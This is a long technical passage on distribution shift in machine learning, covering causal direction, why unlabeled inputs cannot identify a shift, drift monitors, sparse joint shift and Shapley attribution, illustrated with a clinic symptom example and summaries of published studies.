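Jin and colleagues ran a larger retest in language processing, using published results for 55 causal and 50 anticausal tasks. They classified each task by how people had produced the data. Predicting a reviewer's opinion from a review is anticausal because the opinion causes the review, while summarizing an article is causal because the article causes the summary. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points in causal tasks and 1.70 in anticausal ones (p = 0.011). These averages fit the prediction, but results in causal tasks varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.23 points. Jin and colleagues also warn of selection bias, since researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others.

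They had more control in an experiment with English text and a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The cipher is symmetrical, so they set the causal direction by adding noise to the side they chose as the effect. Unlabelled data raised the translation score by 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and by 38 in the anticausal direction. The anticausal models started from a lower score, about 8 compared with 17 to 19, so they had more room to improve.

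Jin and colleagues examined shift itself by comparing published attempts to adapt a model to a new domain using a few labels from that domain. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal tasks and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). The view predicts this difference if P(Y|X) tends to stay the same when the domain changes in causal tasks, although there were few tasks and the same selection bias may apply.

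They also tested the independence assumption more directly, on translations where they knew which text was the original. They used the compressed length of the data under language and translation models in place of Kolmogorov complexity. If the assumption holds, compressing the original first and then the translation given the original should take less space than the reverse order. It did in five of six datasets. For English originals with Spanish translations, for example, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 in the reverse order. The exception was French text translated into English, which took 759 kilobits, compared with 703 in the reverse order. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small size of that dataset may explain the exception, or that the grammar and meaning shared by both texts act as a hidden common cause.

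## The view that inputs alone cannot identify a shift

A clinic that uses the number of patients with a symptom to estimate how many are ill has to assume that only the prevalence of the illness has changed. Its inputs cannot confirm this, because other changes could produce the same inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this objection. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution, including its labels, and of the inputs in the target, a system cannot determine how accurate an arbitrary classifier is in the target without an assumption about the kind of shift.

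This view is compatible with the work on causal direction. Methods such as label-shift estimation add the missing assumption and give correct answers when it holds. The objection is that inputs alone can sometimes refute such an assumption but can never establish it.

### Three explanations for one symptom rate

Suppose the share of patients with the symptom rises from 26% to 38%, as in the label-shift example. If the only change is that the illness has spread, then 30% of all patients and 63% of those with the symptom are now ill.

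The rise could also be a covariate shift, in which the symptom is more common but the share of people with it who are ill stays the same, here at 31%. This would happen if people with the symptom became about 1.7 times as likely to attend.

Alternatively, the illness may be as common as before, and pollen may have raised the symptom's frequency among well patients from 20% to 33.3%. Only 21% of patients with the symptom would then be ill. The table compares the three explanations, in percentages, and also shows the accuracy of two simple rules.

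| What happened | Ill | Ill among those with the symptom | Ill among those without it | Accuracy of calling everyone with the symptom ill | Accuracy of calling nobody ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 | 31 | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| The illness spread | 30 | 63 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Covariate shift | 13 | 31 | 3 | 72 | 87 |
| Pollen | 10 | 21 | 3 | 68 | 90 |

Which rule is better depends on which explanation is true. If the illness has spread, the clinic should call everyone with the symptom ill, but if pollen is responsible, it does much better by calling nobody ill. The illness causes the symptom in all three cases, so knowing the direction of cause and effect doesn't show which explanation is true. Data from more patients wouldn't show this either, because it would only make the 38% figure more precise.

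Many other explanations fit too, since several mechanisms may have changed at once. Without assumptions, the share of people with the symptom who are ill could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Diagnoses would quickly narrow down the possible causes. Among 30 patients with the symptom, the clinic should find about 19 ill if the illness had spread, 9 after a covariate shift and 6 if pollen were responsible. Thirty tests would usually be enough to recognise a spreading illness. Distinguishing a covariate shift (31% ill) from pollen (21% ill) would take about 130 tests for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

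### What a system has to assume

Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy in the target is identifiable if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions together allow just one P(Y|X) in the target. The "if" direction holds because multiplying that P(Y|X) by the known P(X) gives the whole target distribution, which determines the error of any classifier.

For the other direction, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X), called P₁ and P₂, both fit everything the system knows, and that there are two labels, 0 and 1. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever P₁ gives label 1 a higher probability than P₂ does, and 1 wherever P₁ gives it a lower one. At every input where the two versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under P₁. Its error rates therefore differ by

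$$\text{error}_1 - \text{error}_2 = \sum_x P_t(x)\,\big|P_1(Y=1|x) - P_2(Y=1|x)\big|$$

where P_t(x) is the distribution of inputs in the target. The sum is positive whenever the two versions differ on inputs that actually occur. The same data are then compatible with two error rates, and no method can tell which is right. In the clinic, comparing a spreading illness with a covariate shift gives the rule that calls nobody ill, which is wrong for 30% of patients in one case and 13% in the other.

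The proof needs only one such classifier, which may be one nobody would use. For a particular classifier, two explanations can happen to imply the same error. This matters in the example Garg and colleagues use to illustrate the result. Inputs with label 0 and inputs with label 1 follow bell curves of the same width, centered on different values. In the target, the inputs are a mixture of the same two curves in new proportions.

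Label shift and covariate shift both fit the new inputs exactly. Under label shift, the labels have changed in how common they are, while under covariate shift the inputs have changed in how common they are and the chance of each label at any given input has stayed the same.

Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred at −1 for label 0 and +1 for label 1. Half of the source inputs come from each curve, and 80% of the target inputs come from the label 0 curve. A classifier that always predicts 0 is wrong in 20% of target cases under label shift and 33.5% under covariate shift. A classifier that predicts 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones is wrong in 15.9% of target cases under either shift. Garg and colleagues write that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is too strong, as the second classifier shows. One term in their derivation also has the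 wrong sign, but their proposition does not depend on the example.

They conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is correct under covariate shift will be wrong for some classifiers under label shift, and vice versa. Importance weighting had this problem in the music service simulations. Without labels, the only solution is to add assumptions, and one candidate is that few mechanisms change at once.

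Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, has the same problem. It scores how badly each label fits an input and includes every label that scores below a threshold. It uses labelled cases to set the threshold so that the sets contain the true label at a required rate, such as 90%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) requires this rate for each class separately, so that good results on common classes cannot hide failures on a rare one.

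Two targets can share the same inputs and the same labelled source data but need different thresholds. For instance, a disease might occur only in patients with a fever in one target, but also in patients without a fever in the other. A rule that has to cover 90% of the ill in both targets must list the disease as a possibility for many patients without a fever. In the first target, those extra listings are useless. A rule could guarantee coverage in any target by listing every label for every patient, but its output would be uninformative.

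Han and colleagues prove that any rule that uses no target labels has this drawback in one target or the other, however many inputs it receives. They also calculate that halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled cases of a class before it can leave that class out of any set. The impossibility result applies when the shift is unrestricted, and they note that guarantees without target labels exist under covariate shift and label shift.

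### Why inputs can never refute covariate shift

Of the common assumptions, covariate shift is the hardest to test. Take any new distribution of inputs, provided that all of them also occurred in the source, and combine it with the old relation between inputs and labels:

$$Q(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_s(y|x)$$

where P_s is the source distribution. Q is a proper joint distribution. Its inputs match the new ones exactly, and its P(Y|X) is the old one by definition. A covariate shift can therefore explain any change in P(X) whatsoever. In the clinic it could explain a symptom rate of 38%, but equally one of 2% or 95%.

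A claim of label shift is easier to refute. If a symptom appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, its overall rate must lie between 20% and 80%, however common the illness is. In a large enough sample, a rate of 10% would show that something besides the prevalence of the illness had changed.

More informative inputs make this test stronger. Suppose a second symptom appears in 60% of the ill and 10% of the well, independently of the first within each group. At the original prevalence, 15% of patients show it. If the first symptom rises to 38% because the illness has spread, the second should rise to 25%. If pollen causes the rise and affects only the first symptom, the second stays at 15%, so the clinic can tell the two explanations apart.

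Data on two symptoms still can't rule out a covariate shift, which could produce any mix of them. If both symptoms become more common, as they would if the illness were spreading, a covariate shift would mean that 17% of patients are ill, while a label shift would mean that 30% are. With one symptom, the figures were 13% and 30%. The two estimates get closer as the inputs better separate the ill from the well, and they agree only when the inputs determine the label.

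Covariate shift is also consistent with inputs that never occurred in the source. If a clinic for adults starts to see children, there is no old P(Y|X) for children that could differ from the new one. But the covariate shift assumption then no longer determines the model's accuracy, which is why Garg and colleagues include the overlap of inputs when they state the assumption.

With enough data, one can always reweight old cases to match the new inputs, as long as the old cases cover them. A close match therefore shows only that the reweighting worked, and is no evidence that the old labels still apply.

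### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

The new definition of sepsis would cause a pure concept shift, with P(X) unchanged, if the same patients kept arriving with the same measurements. A monitor without new labels can use only the old data and the new inputs. The model's predictions and confidence add no information, since the model computes them from the inputs. The monitor's output is therefore distributed exactly as if nothing had changed. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it will also go off in 5% of pure concept shifts, however much harm they do.

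Nguyen and colleagues tried this on their monitor for tabular foundation models. After pretraining on millions of synthetic datasets, these models can make predictions for a new table without further training. To set the alarm level for the retraining test described earlier, the researchers first run the test on 50 batches of familiar data. They raise an alarm if the loss on the old labelled cases is lower after a new batch than it was after about 95% of the familiar batches.

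The experiment compared two artificial shifts on ten datasets. The first changed the mix of labels in a batch and kept the inputs typical of each label. The second, a concept shift, left the inputs alone and swapped the labels, so that cases of one class now counted as another. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that the monitor ranks a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

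Swapping the labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of the ten datasets, but the detection AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, a dataset of forest types, accuracy fell by 87 points and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this rise to their sampling, which had slightly altered that dataset's inputs.

The monitor detected changes in the mix of labels far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven datasets. It failed on bank marketing and on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, where the classes' inputs are so similar that even a large change in the mix barely affects P(X). The changes in the mix of labels hardly reduced accuracy, so in this comparison the monitor mostly detected shifts that did little damage and missed those that greatly reduced accuracy.

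Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) found a similar result with a subtler change. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, they fitted a structural causal model to a survey on mental health among technology workers and trained a classifier to predict who had sought treatment. They then simulated a change in attitudes that makes people less inclined to seek professional help when their mental health interferes with their work. To do this, they weakened the causal link from work interference to treatment in 20 steps, to half its original strength. Treatment does not affect any other variable in their graph, so the distribution of the 22 inputs stayed the same.

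The classifier's precision, the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It dropped below 0.7, the minimum that Lafrance and colleagues had set, when the link was roughly a third weaker. None of their three kinds of label-free monitor gave a reliable alarm. One that compared each input with its old distribution gave an alarm when the link was 5% weaker but not when it was 20% weaker, so its alarms looked like sampling noise.

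Labels alone would not have helped much either. The share of people who had sought treatment differed significantly from the original at only one of the 21 settings tested. Someone would have to match each person's label with that person's answers to find the change.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar test on credit scoring, using 1.37 million loans from 11 years and tracking the inputs and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. Artificial changes to the inputs affected these measures, but a pure concept shift did not change any of them in any period. The real loans also drifted over the years, and in later periods this drift alone raised the combined warning score to its maximum.

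All three experiments changed the labels, or how they arise, while holding the inputs fixed by design. Because of that design, the monitors would have failed on any other data too. The experiments do show that a model can lose nearly all its accuracy while every label-free measure looks normal, but they do not show how often real changes leave the inputs unchanged.

### Novelty and harm

Even when a shift does change the inputs, the size of the change is a poor guide to the damage. Nguyen and colleagues show why with a short identity. Let ℓ(x, y) be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, and let r be the ratio of a case's probability in the target to its probability in the source. If every case that can occur in the target could also occur in the source, then

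$$\text{accuracy lost} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[(r(x,y) - 1)\,\ell(x,y)\big], \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{P_t(x,y)}{P_s(x,y)}$$

Cases that the model gets right add nothing to the loss, because ℓ is zero for them. The loss therefore changes only if the model's mistakes become more or less common, whereas a measure of novelty also depends on changes in the inputs that the model handles well.

The rule that calls everyone with the symptom ill makes two kinds of mistake. At the start, 18% of patients are well but have the symptom, and 2% are ill without it. If the illness spreads until 38% show the symptom, these shares become 14% and 6%. The total error stays at 20% in this case, but it rises to 28% under a covariate shift and 32% with pollen. The change in the inputs is identical in all three cases, but the rule loses 0, 8 and 12 points of accuracy respectively.

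Under the identity, a large change in the inputs can also improve accuracy. In one of the study's 14 natural shifts, a model trained on census data became 9.4 points more accurate. A standard two-sample test on the inputs raised an alarm every time, but Nguyen and colleagues' own monitor did not raise any. Their monitor did raise an alarm in at least 92% of runs on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. They conclude that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly.

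They also tried a combined monitor, which raises an alarm only if the model's average confidence has fallen as well. With one of the two models they studied, the average rate at which harmless shifts correctly triggered no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the detection rate for harmful shifts fell from 80% to 77%. The combined monitor relies on the model being less confident where it is more often wrong. If the model were overconfident, the monitor would suppress alarms that should have gone off, and a pure concept shift would not change the model's confidence.

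Large samples make the problem worse, since a test with enough data will detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of supply-chain models in use, in which every test for a change in distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

### Monitoring without a guarantee

The usual reply is that real changes seldom leave the inputs completely unchanged. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) accept that a pure concept shift cannot be detected without labels, but they distinguish it from "mixture drift", in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. Monitoring the inputs can detect mixture drift, such as the change during a pollen season. An alarm does not show which of the two distributions changed, but it can prompt someone to collect labels.

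Some methods go further and estimate the harm itself, often successfully. Garg and colleagues propose one in the same paper as their impossibility result. If a model is wrong on 10% of labelled source cases, they find the confidence level that 10% of the source cases fall below. If 18% of the target cases fall below that level, they estimate that the model is wrong on 18% of the target cases.

On natural variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimated accuracy was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. On satellite images, the method's error was 2.7 points, compared with 12.8. The method did worse when the target contained subtypes of a class that were missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal, with average errors between 7 and 18 points on four datasets. The rival methods had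 even larger errors there.

Part of this success may come from the benchmarks. People can usually tell what a photograph shows by looking at it, so the picture nearly determines the label, and P(Y|X) can change little unless the meaning of the label changes. P(Y|X) can change far more when X is a symptom that appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the well. Good results on photographs are therefore weak evidence about medicine or lending, where similar inputs often lead to different outcomes.

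Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors. They use labelled source data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, then track the share of new cases above it. They raise an alarm when that share rises too far above the original rate of large errors. The second model can be crude, because it only has to rank cases roughly in the right order. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but still picked out 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors. Usually at most a quarter of the cases they flagged were false discoveries.

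The method has a proven limit on false alarms, but the proof assumes that cases the second model flags despite their small true error are no more common in the new data than in the source. Amoukou and colleagues say that this assumption does not always hold exactly, but report that the violations were small in realistic settings. Checking the assumption in use would require the labels that the method is meant to do without.

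The assumption also protects only against false alarms. If errors increase on inputs that used to be easy, the second model still rates those inputs as safe, so there is no alarm. The experiments that tested its ranking on the four datasets did not test for this weakness. The researchers created a shift by leaving some groups out of the training data and adding them back later, which changed the inputs but not the relation between inputs and labels within each dataset. This is a covariate shift, the kind that a second model trained on old errors is most likely to detect.

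## The view that few mechanisms change at once, so the change can be located

Covariate shift and label shift each specify in advance the one distribution that changes. A more flexible assumption, often called sparse mechanism shift, is that few mechanisms change at once, but any of them could. A system that relies on this assumption can choose the explanation of the new inputs that requires the fewest mechanisms to change. If that explanation is unique and gives a single P(Y|X), the system has located the shift and can also estimate its harm without new labels.

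The assumption draws on the independence of mechanisms. If nothing links the spread of an illness to the amount of pollen in the air, an epidemic and a bad pollen season will start in the same week only by coincidence. The assumption is less plausible when a model moves to a new hospital, where the patients, equipment and procedures may all differ.

Whether a change is sparse also depends on how one factors the joint distribution. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The total divergence between source and target splits in two ways:

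$$KL_{X,Y} = KL_Y + KL_{X|Y} = KL_X + KL_{Y|X}$$

Suppose an illness spreads from 10% to 30% of patients. The first split, P(Y)P(X|Y), follows the causal order and puts the whole divergence in P(Y). The second split puts 22% of it in P(X) and 78% in P(Y|X), so a single change looks like two.

Maia Polo and colleagues estimate these terms by training classifiers to tell source cases from target cases, then test each term separately. In one experiment, they mixed a growing share of handwritten digits from a second collection into the first. They found changes in P(X) and P(X|Y) but no clear change in P(Y) or P(Y|X), which suggested reweighting the source cases to match the target inputs. A model trained on the reweighted cases predicted better.

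These tests need labels from both the source and the target. Maia Polo and colleagues also sketch a test for changes in P(X|Y) that doesn't need target labels, but it requires a good estimate of the target P(Y), for example from a survey of how common an illness is.

Unlabelled data on a single symptom are not enough to locate the change, because a spreading illness or a pollen season could each produce the rise from 26% to 38% through a change in one mechanism.

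### What a second symptom adds

Suppose the clinic also records the second symptom from the earlier example, which appears in 60% of the ill and 10% of the well, independently of the first within each group. The clinic can now compare each explanation with the share of patients who have the first symptom, the second, and both. The table gives these shares as percentages.

| What happened | Ill | First symptom | Second symptom | Both symptoms |
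|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 10 | 26 | 15 | 6.6 |
| The illness spreads | 30 | 38 | 25 | 15.8 |
| The first symptom rises to 33.3% among the well | 10 | 38 | 15 | 7.8 |
| The first symptom rises to 33.3% and the second to 21.1% among the well | 10 | 38 | 25 | 11.1 |
| The same, but well people now often have both symptoms together | 10 | 38 | 25 | 15.8 |
| The illness spreads, and the second symptom falls to 26.7% among the ill | 30 | 38 | 15 | 7.8 |

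The frequency of the second symptom distinguishes an epidemic from pollen that makes only the first more common. When both symptoms become more common among the well, each can be as common as in an epidemic. However, only 11.1% of patients then have both, compared with 15.8% in the epidemic, because illness tends to cause both symptoms in the same person. Telling these figures apart reliably would take several hundred patients.

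This comparison relies on the symptoms being independent among well people. Suppose a cold gives some otherwise well people both symptoms, so that 12.2% of well people have both instead of the 7.0% expected under independence. Then 15.8% of all patients have both symptoms, and the records are identical to those of an epidemic, although only 10% of patients are ill.

If the dependence between symptoms can change without limit, recording more symptoms does not help. Any new data could then be explained, at any prevalence, by supposing that the symptoms now have the same distribution among the ill as among the well. That explanation changes only P(X|Y), so it counts as a single change if P(X|Y) is a single mechanism. Counting changes is informative only if each symptom has its own mechanism.

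The third and last rows of data in the table also match exactly. In one, pollen has changed a single mechanism, while in the other both the prevalence of the illness and the frequency of the second symptom among the ill have changed. A clinic that assumes sparse change would choose the pollen explanation and conclude that 10% of patients are ill. If the other explanation were true, the clinic would miss a threefold rise in the illness.

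### Checking label shift against surplus inputs

A general version of the two-symptom check appears in an appendix by Lipton and colleagues. Their estimate of the new label shares has as many equations as unknowns, so the classifier's outputs fit it exactly and cannot test the assumption behind it. The rest of the input is surplus information that can. If w(y) is the ratio of a label's new share to its old one, label shift implies for any function g of the inputs that

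$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(Y)\,g(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g(X)]$$

We can therefore check for label shift by weighting each old case by the estimated w(y) and comparing the weighted old inputs with the new ones. Lipton and colleagues suggest a kernel two-sample test, which compares the two samples on a large family of functions g at once. If the difference is much larger than sampling error would produce, label shift is not a good approximation.

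In the clinic example, weighting the old cases by the estimate from the first symptom predicts that 25% of patients have the second symptom and 15.8% have both. Finding the second symptom in 15% of patients, or both symptoms in 11.1%, would refute label shift. The test needs no target labels, but a failure does not show which other change occurred. Label shift can also pass the test when it is false, as with the cold that causes both symptoms.

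### Sparse joint shift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, developed a formal model of sparse change that includes label shift as a special case. In a sparse joint shift, the label and a few features may change together in any way, but the remaining features keep their old distribution given those features and the label. More exactly, a shift is m-sparse if there is a set I of at most m features such that

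$$P_t(X_{\text{rest}}\,|\,X_I, Y) = P_s(X_{\text{rest}}\,|\,X_I, Y)$$

With m = 0, this is label shift. One of their examples is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. After two years, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but customers who leave in a given state have the same other features as before.

The definition refers to distributions and needs no causal graph, so sparsity is not simply the number of mechanisms that changed. A change in the label's distribution is always allowed and does not count towards sparsity, so both explanations in the matching pair above are 1-sparse. But a change in one mechanism may require more than one feature in the set I. Suppose an illness causes fever, fever causes sweating, and a hot summer makes everyone sweat more. Only the mechanism for sweating has changed, but the share of sweating patients who have a fever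 changes too, so I must include both features.

Chen and colleagues prove that under a certain condition, the source distribution and the target inputs determine the whole target distribution. Suppose the true shift has the set I and a rival explanation has the set J. The ratio of target to source probability then depends only on X_I and Y in the true explanation, where it is w, and only on X_J and Y in the rival, where it is v. Let X_R be the features in neither set. Since both explanations produce the same inputs,

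$$\sum_y P_s(x_R, x_{I\cup J}, y)\,\big[w(x_I,y) - v(x_J,y)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } x_R$$

The bracket does not depend on x_R. For fixed values of the features in I and J, P_s(x_R, x_{I∪J}, y) gives one function of x_R for each label y. If these functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, every bracket must be zero, so the rival is the true distribution.

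With two labels, the condition requires the remaining features to distinguish the ill from the well among patients who have the same values for all the features in I and J. Labelled source data are enough to check whether this holds for each pair of candidate sets, but not whether the shift is sparse.

There must also be some remaining features. Chen and colleagues note that none may remain if m is more than half the number of features, and in the clinic example even exactly half is too many. With two symptoms and m = 1, the true explanation may involve the first symptom and the rival explanation may involve the second, as in the pair of matching rows. A third symptom would distinguish the two explanations. If it appeared in 50% of the ill and 10% of the well, independently of the others, its overall rate would be 14% at a prevalence of 10% and 22% at a prevalence of 30%.

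When too few features remain, a sparse joint shift can also fit a different kind of change. Suppose both symptoms have become more common among the well, so that 11.1% of patients have both. The same records would result if 30% of patients were ill and the first symptom now appeared in 48.9% of the ill and 33.3% of the well. This explanation is a 1-sparse joint shift, but it puts the prevalence at three times its true value. An unaffected third symptom would again reveal the mistake, since its rate would be 14%, not the 22% expected if 30% of patients were ill.

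### Estimating a sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues propose SEES, an estimation method that reweights the old inputs to match the new ones. The weights can depend only on the label and a few features. The version for continuous features penalises weights that depend on many of them, and the version for discrete features tries each set of m features in turn. Applying the weights to the model's errors on old cases gives an estimate of its accuracy on new ones without target labels.

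The first test of the method used data from COVID-19 tests, with an artificial shift imitating a variant more dangerous to older people. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target data, this rose to 50% of the younger and 80% of the older. The distributions of most features changed, but that of age did not. The method still correctly selected age as the shifted feature. The causal change was in how often people of a given age tested positive, so a reader who took "age shifted" to mean a change in the mix of ages would misread the result.

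The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, compared with 26.3 for Lipton and colleagues' label-shift method and 1.6 for a method that assumes covariate shift. Chen and colleagues built the shift to be sparse, so the result shows what the method can do when its assumption holds.

They also tested the method on natural differences between US states and between years. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of each estimate of the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

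| Prediction task | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, across states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, across states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, across years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues report error reductions of up to 66%, the largest being for the continuous version compared with the covariate-shift method on insurance data. Compared with the label-shift method on the same data, the continuous version reduces error by 19%, while the discrete version does slightly worse than the label-shift method. In artificial shifts, the error often grew as more features changed together with the label. The results on natural data suggest that allowing joint changes is useful, but they are only indirect evidence that the shifts were sparse.

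### Fit, nesting and changes within groups

Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that the set of features that best fits the new inputs may not be the right one. Covariate shift would always fit them exactly, whether or not it had occurred. Another problem is that the discrete version of SEES scores different candidate sets on different combinations of features, so the scores are not strictly comparable and it may miss the best set.

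Tasche also proves that if the definition of sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it holds for every larger set that contains it. Pure label shift, for example, satisfies the definition with any set of features. A set that satisfies the definition may therefore include features that did not change, so anyone who wants to locate the shift has to look for the smallest set that satisfies it.

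In Tasche's version of the identifiability theorem, the condition resembles the invertible confusion matrix in label-shift estimation, but it must hold separately within each group of cases that are alike in the features that may have shifted. An accurate classifier is likely to satisfy it. The condition fails if the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what those features provide.

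Unlabelled data can sometimes help to tell a sparse joint shift from a covariate shift. Suppose the clinic knows that one of the two has occurred, and that the first symptom is the only feature that may have shifted. At first, 25% of patients with that symptom also have the second. If the first symptom becomes more common because people with it are more likely to attend, this figure stays at 25%, but if pollen is the cause, it falls to 21%. Tasche shows that when the other inputs keep their distribution given the shifted features, and the identifiability condition is met, the shift is either both a sparse joint shift and a covariate shift or neither. So if the figure stayed at 25%, the clinic could use the simpler covariate-shift methods.

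Some shifts change prevalence within groups but not overall. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives the example of a disease that affects 20% of younger people and 40% of older people in the source, but 10% and 50% in the target. If the two age groups are the same size, overall prevalence is 30% in both the source and the target.

Suppose the disease produces a symptom in 80% of the ill and 20% of the well at any age. The symptom then appears in 38% of people both before and after the change, so a clinic that looked at the symptom and age separately would notice no change. But the symptom's rate falls from 32% to 26% among the younger people and rises from 44% to 50% among the older ones.

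Teisseyre and Mielniczuk assume that the user knows which features z, such as age, may have a new relation to the label, and that the other features x keep their distribution given z and the label. The correction is then

$$P_t(y|x,z) = \frac{P_s(y|x,z)\,\dfrac{P_t(y|z)}{P_s(y|z)}}{\sum_{y'} P_s(y'|x,z)\,\dfrac{P_t(y'|z)}{P_s(y'|z)}}$$

The chance of disease falls from 50% to 31% for a younger person with the symptom and rises from 73% to 80% for an older person with it. A change in the age mix alone would require no correction, because the formula contains only the ratio of the new P(y|z) to the old one.

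Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate the new P(y|z) without target labels by alternating between computing the probability of each label and refitting a regression of the label on z. They report better balanced accuracy than existing methods on a medical database, particularly when the relation between z and the label changed but the overall proportion of each label did not.

### Sharing out a change among known mechanisms

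If the causal graph is known, researchers can also try to estimate how much each mechanism contributed to a change. Budhathoki and colleagues (2021) developed a method for changes in a distribution. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, adapted the idea to changes in a model's performance, since the size of a change in a mechanism may not match its effect on a particular model.

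The method replaces some of the source distribution's mechanisms with their target versions, then reweights source cases to estimate how the model would perform on the resulting distribution. Zhang and colleagues repeat this for every combination of mechanisms. Each mechanism's share of the change in performance is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. This is the average effect of replacing that mechanism, over all the orders in which one could replace the mechanisms.

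The rule that calls everyone with the first symptom ill is wrong for 20% of patients at the start. If the illness spreads from 10% to 30% of patients and pollen raises the share of well patients with the symptom from 20% to 33.3%, the error rate rises to 29.3%. The spread alone would leave it at 20%, while pollen alone would raise it to 32%.

Replacing the prevalence first therefore adds nothing, and replacing it after the pollen subtracts 2.7 points, so its average effect is −1.3 points. Replacing the pollen adds 12 points if done first and 9.3 if done second, for an average of 10.7. The two averages add up to the total increase of 9.3 points. The average for prevalence is negative because the spread of the illness slightly reduced the harm that pollen did to this rule.

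This calculation requires labels from the target, because it uses the new mechanisms of the label and of any variables that the label causes. Budhathoki and colleagues' approach also requires target labels whenever the label is one of the variables. Without them, a system could only attribute changes among its inputs. Zhang and colleagues further assume that every variable in the graph is observed and that target cases resemble cases that could occur in the source.

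One case study moved a model of deaths in intensive care from hospitals in the US Midwest to hospitals in the South, using only 250 records from the South. Some older patients had been removed from the training data to create a known difference in age. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this rise to age. Training a new model with additional older patients reduced the performance drop by 36.6%. This suggests that the attribution was useful, though the true shares of the other mechanisms were unknown.

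### What a wrong graph does

Suppose the share of people who are ill rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes. A rule that calls nobody ill then has an error rate 20 points higher. With the correct graph, illness → symptom, the method attributes all 20 points to prevalence. With the arrow reversed, the mechanisms are P(symptom) and P(illness|symptom), and both have changed, so the method attributes 4.9 points to the symptom becoming more common and 15.1 points to a change in how the symptom causes the illness, although the symptom does not cause the illness.

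The total is correct with either graph, so checking it does not reveal a wrong graph. Zhang and colleagues show the same problem with a linear model, whose loss changes by the same amount whether X causes Y and the mean of X has shifted, or Y causes X and the mean of Y has shifted. They conclude that attributing the change requires causal knowledge from elsewhere. Algorithms that learn graphs from data rely on strong assumptions and often leave several graphs possible.

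When they analysed a simulated shift with the causal arrow reversed, the method divided the change between P(Y) and P(X|Y). They argue that such a result may still be meaningful, though less succinct. That is reasonable if the purpose is to describe the data, but a wrong graph can lead someone to try to repair a mechanism that does not exist.

The direction of the arrow is sometimes debatable even when the variables are simple. In a second case study, on detecting tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, Zhang and colleagues drew an arrow from image to label because pathologists had labelled the images by looking at them. They attributed most of the loss in accuracy to a change in P(X), the distribution of images. Someone interested in the tumour itself could draw the arrow the other way, since tumours affect how tissue looks. The same loss would then have to be attributed to differences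 between hospitals in how common tumours were or in how tissue with and without tumours looked.

### Tracing shifts through deployed systems

Engineers know part of a deployed system's causal graph because they built the system. Raw records determine features, which determine predictions, which determine decisions. Leest and colleagues (2025) proposed drawing these connections as a map and applying Shapley attribution to it in stages. An engineer who noticed a shift in a company's ranking of promotions would first find the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component within it, and finally consider changes in the outside world.

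The map also includes variables that describe how the system is running, such as the age of a data table or the version of a model. If the attribution points to one of these, the engineer has found the cause. If it points to customers' activity but to none of the known influences on activity, the cause is still unknown, because it could be an unnoticed fault in the data or an unrecorded change in the customers' lives. The 2025 paper is a proposal and research agenda, and does not test how often the attribution is right.

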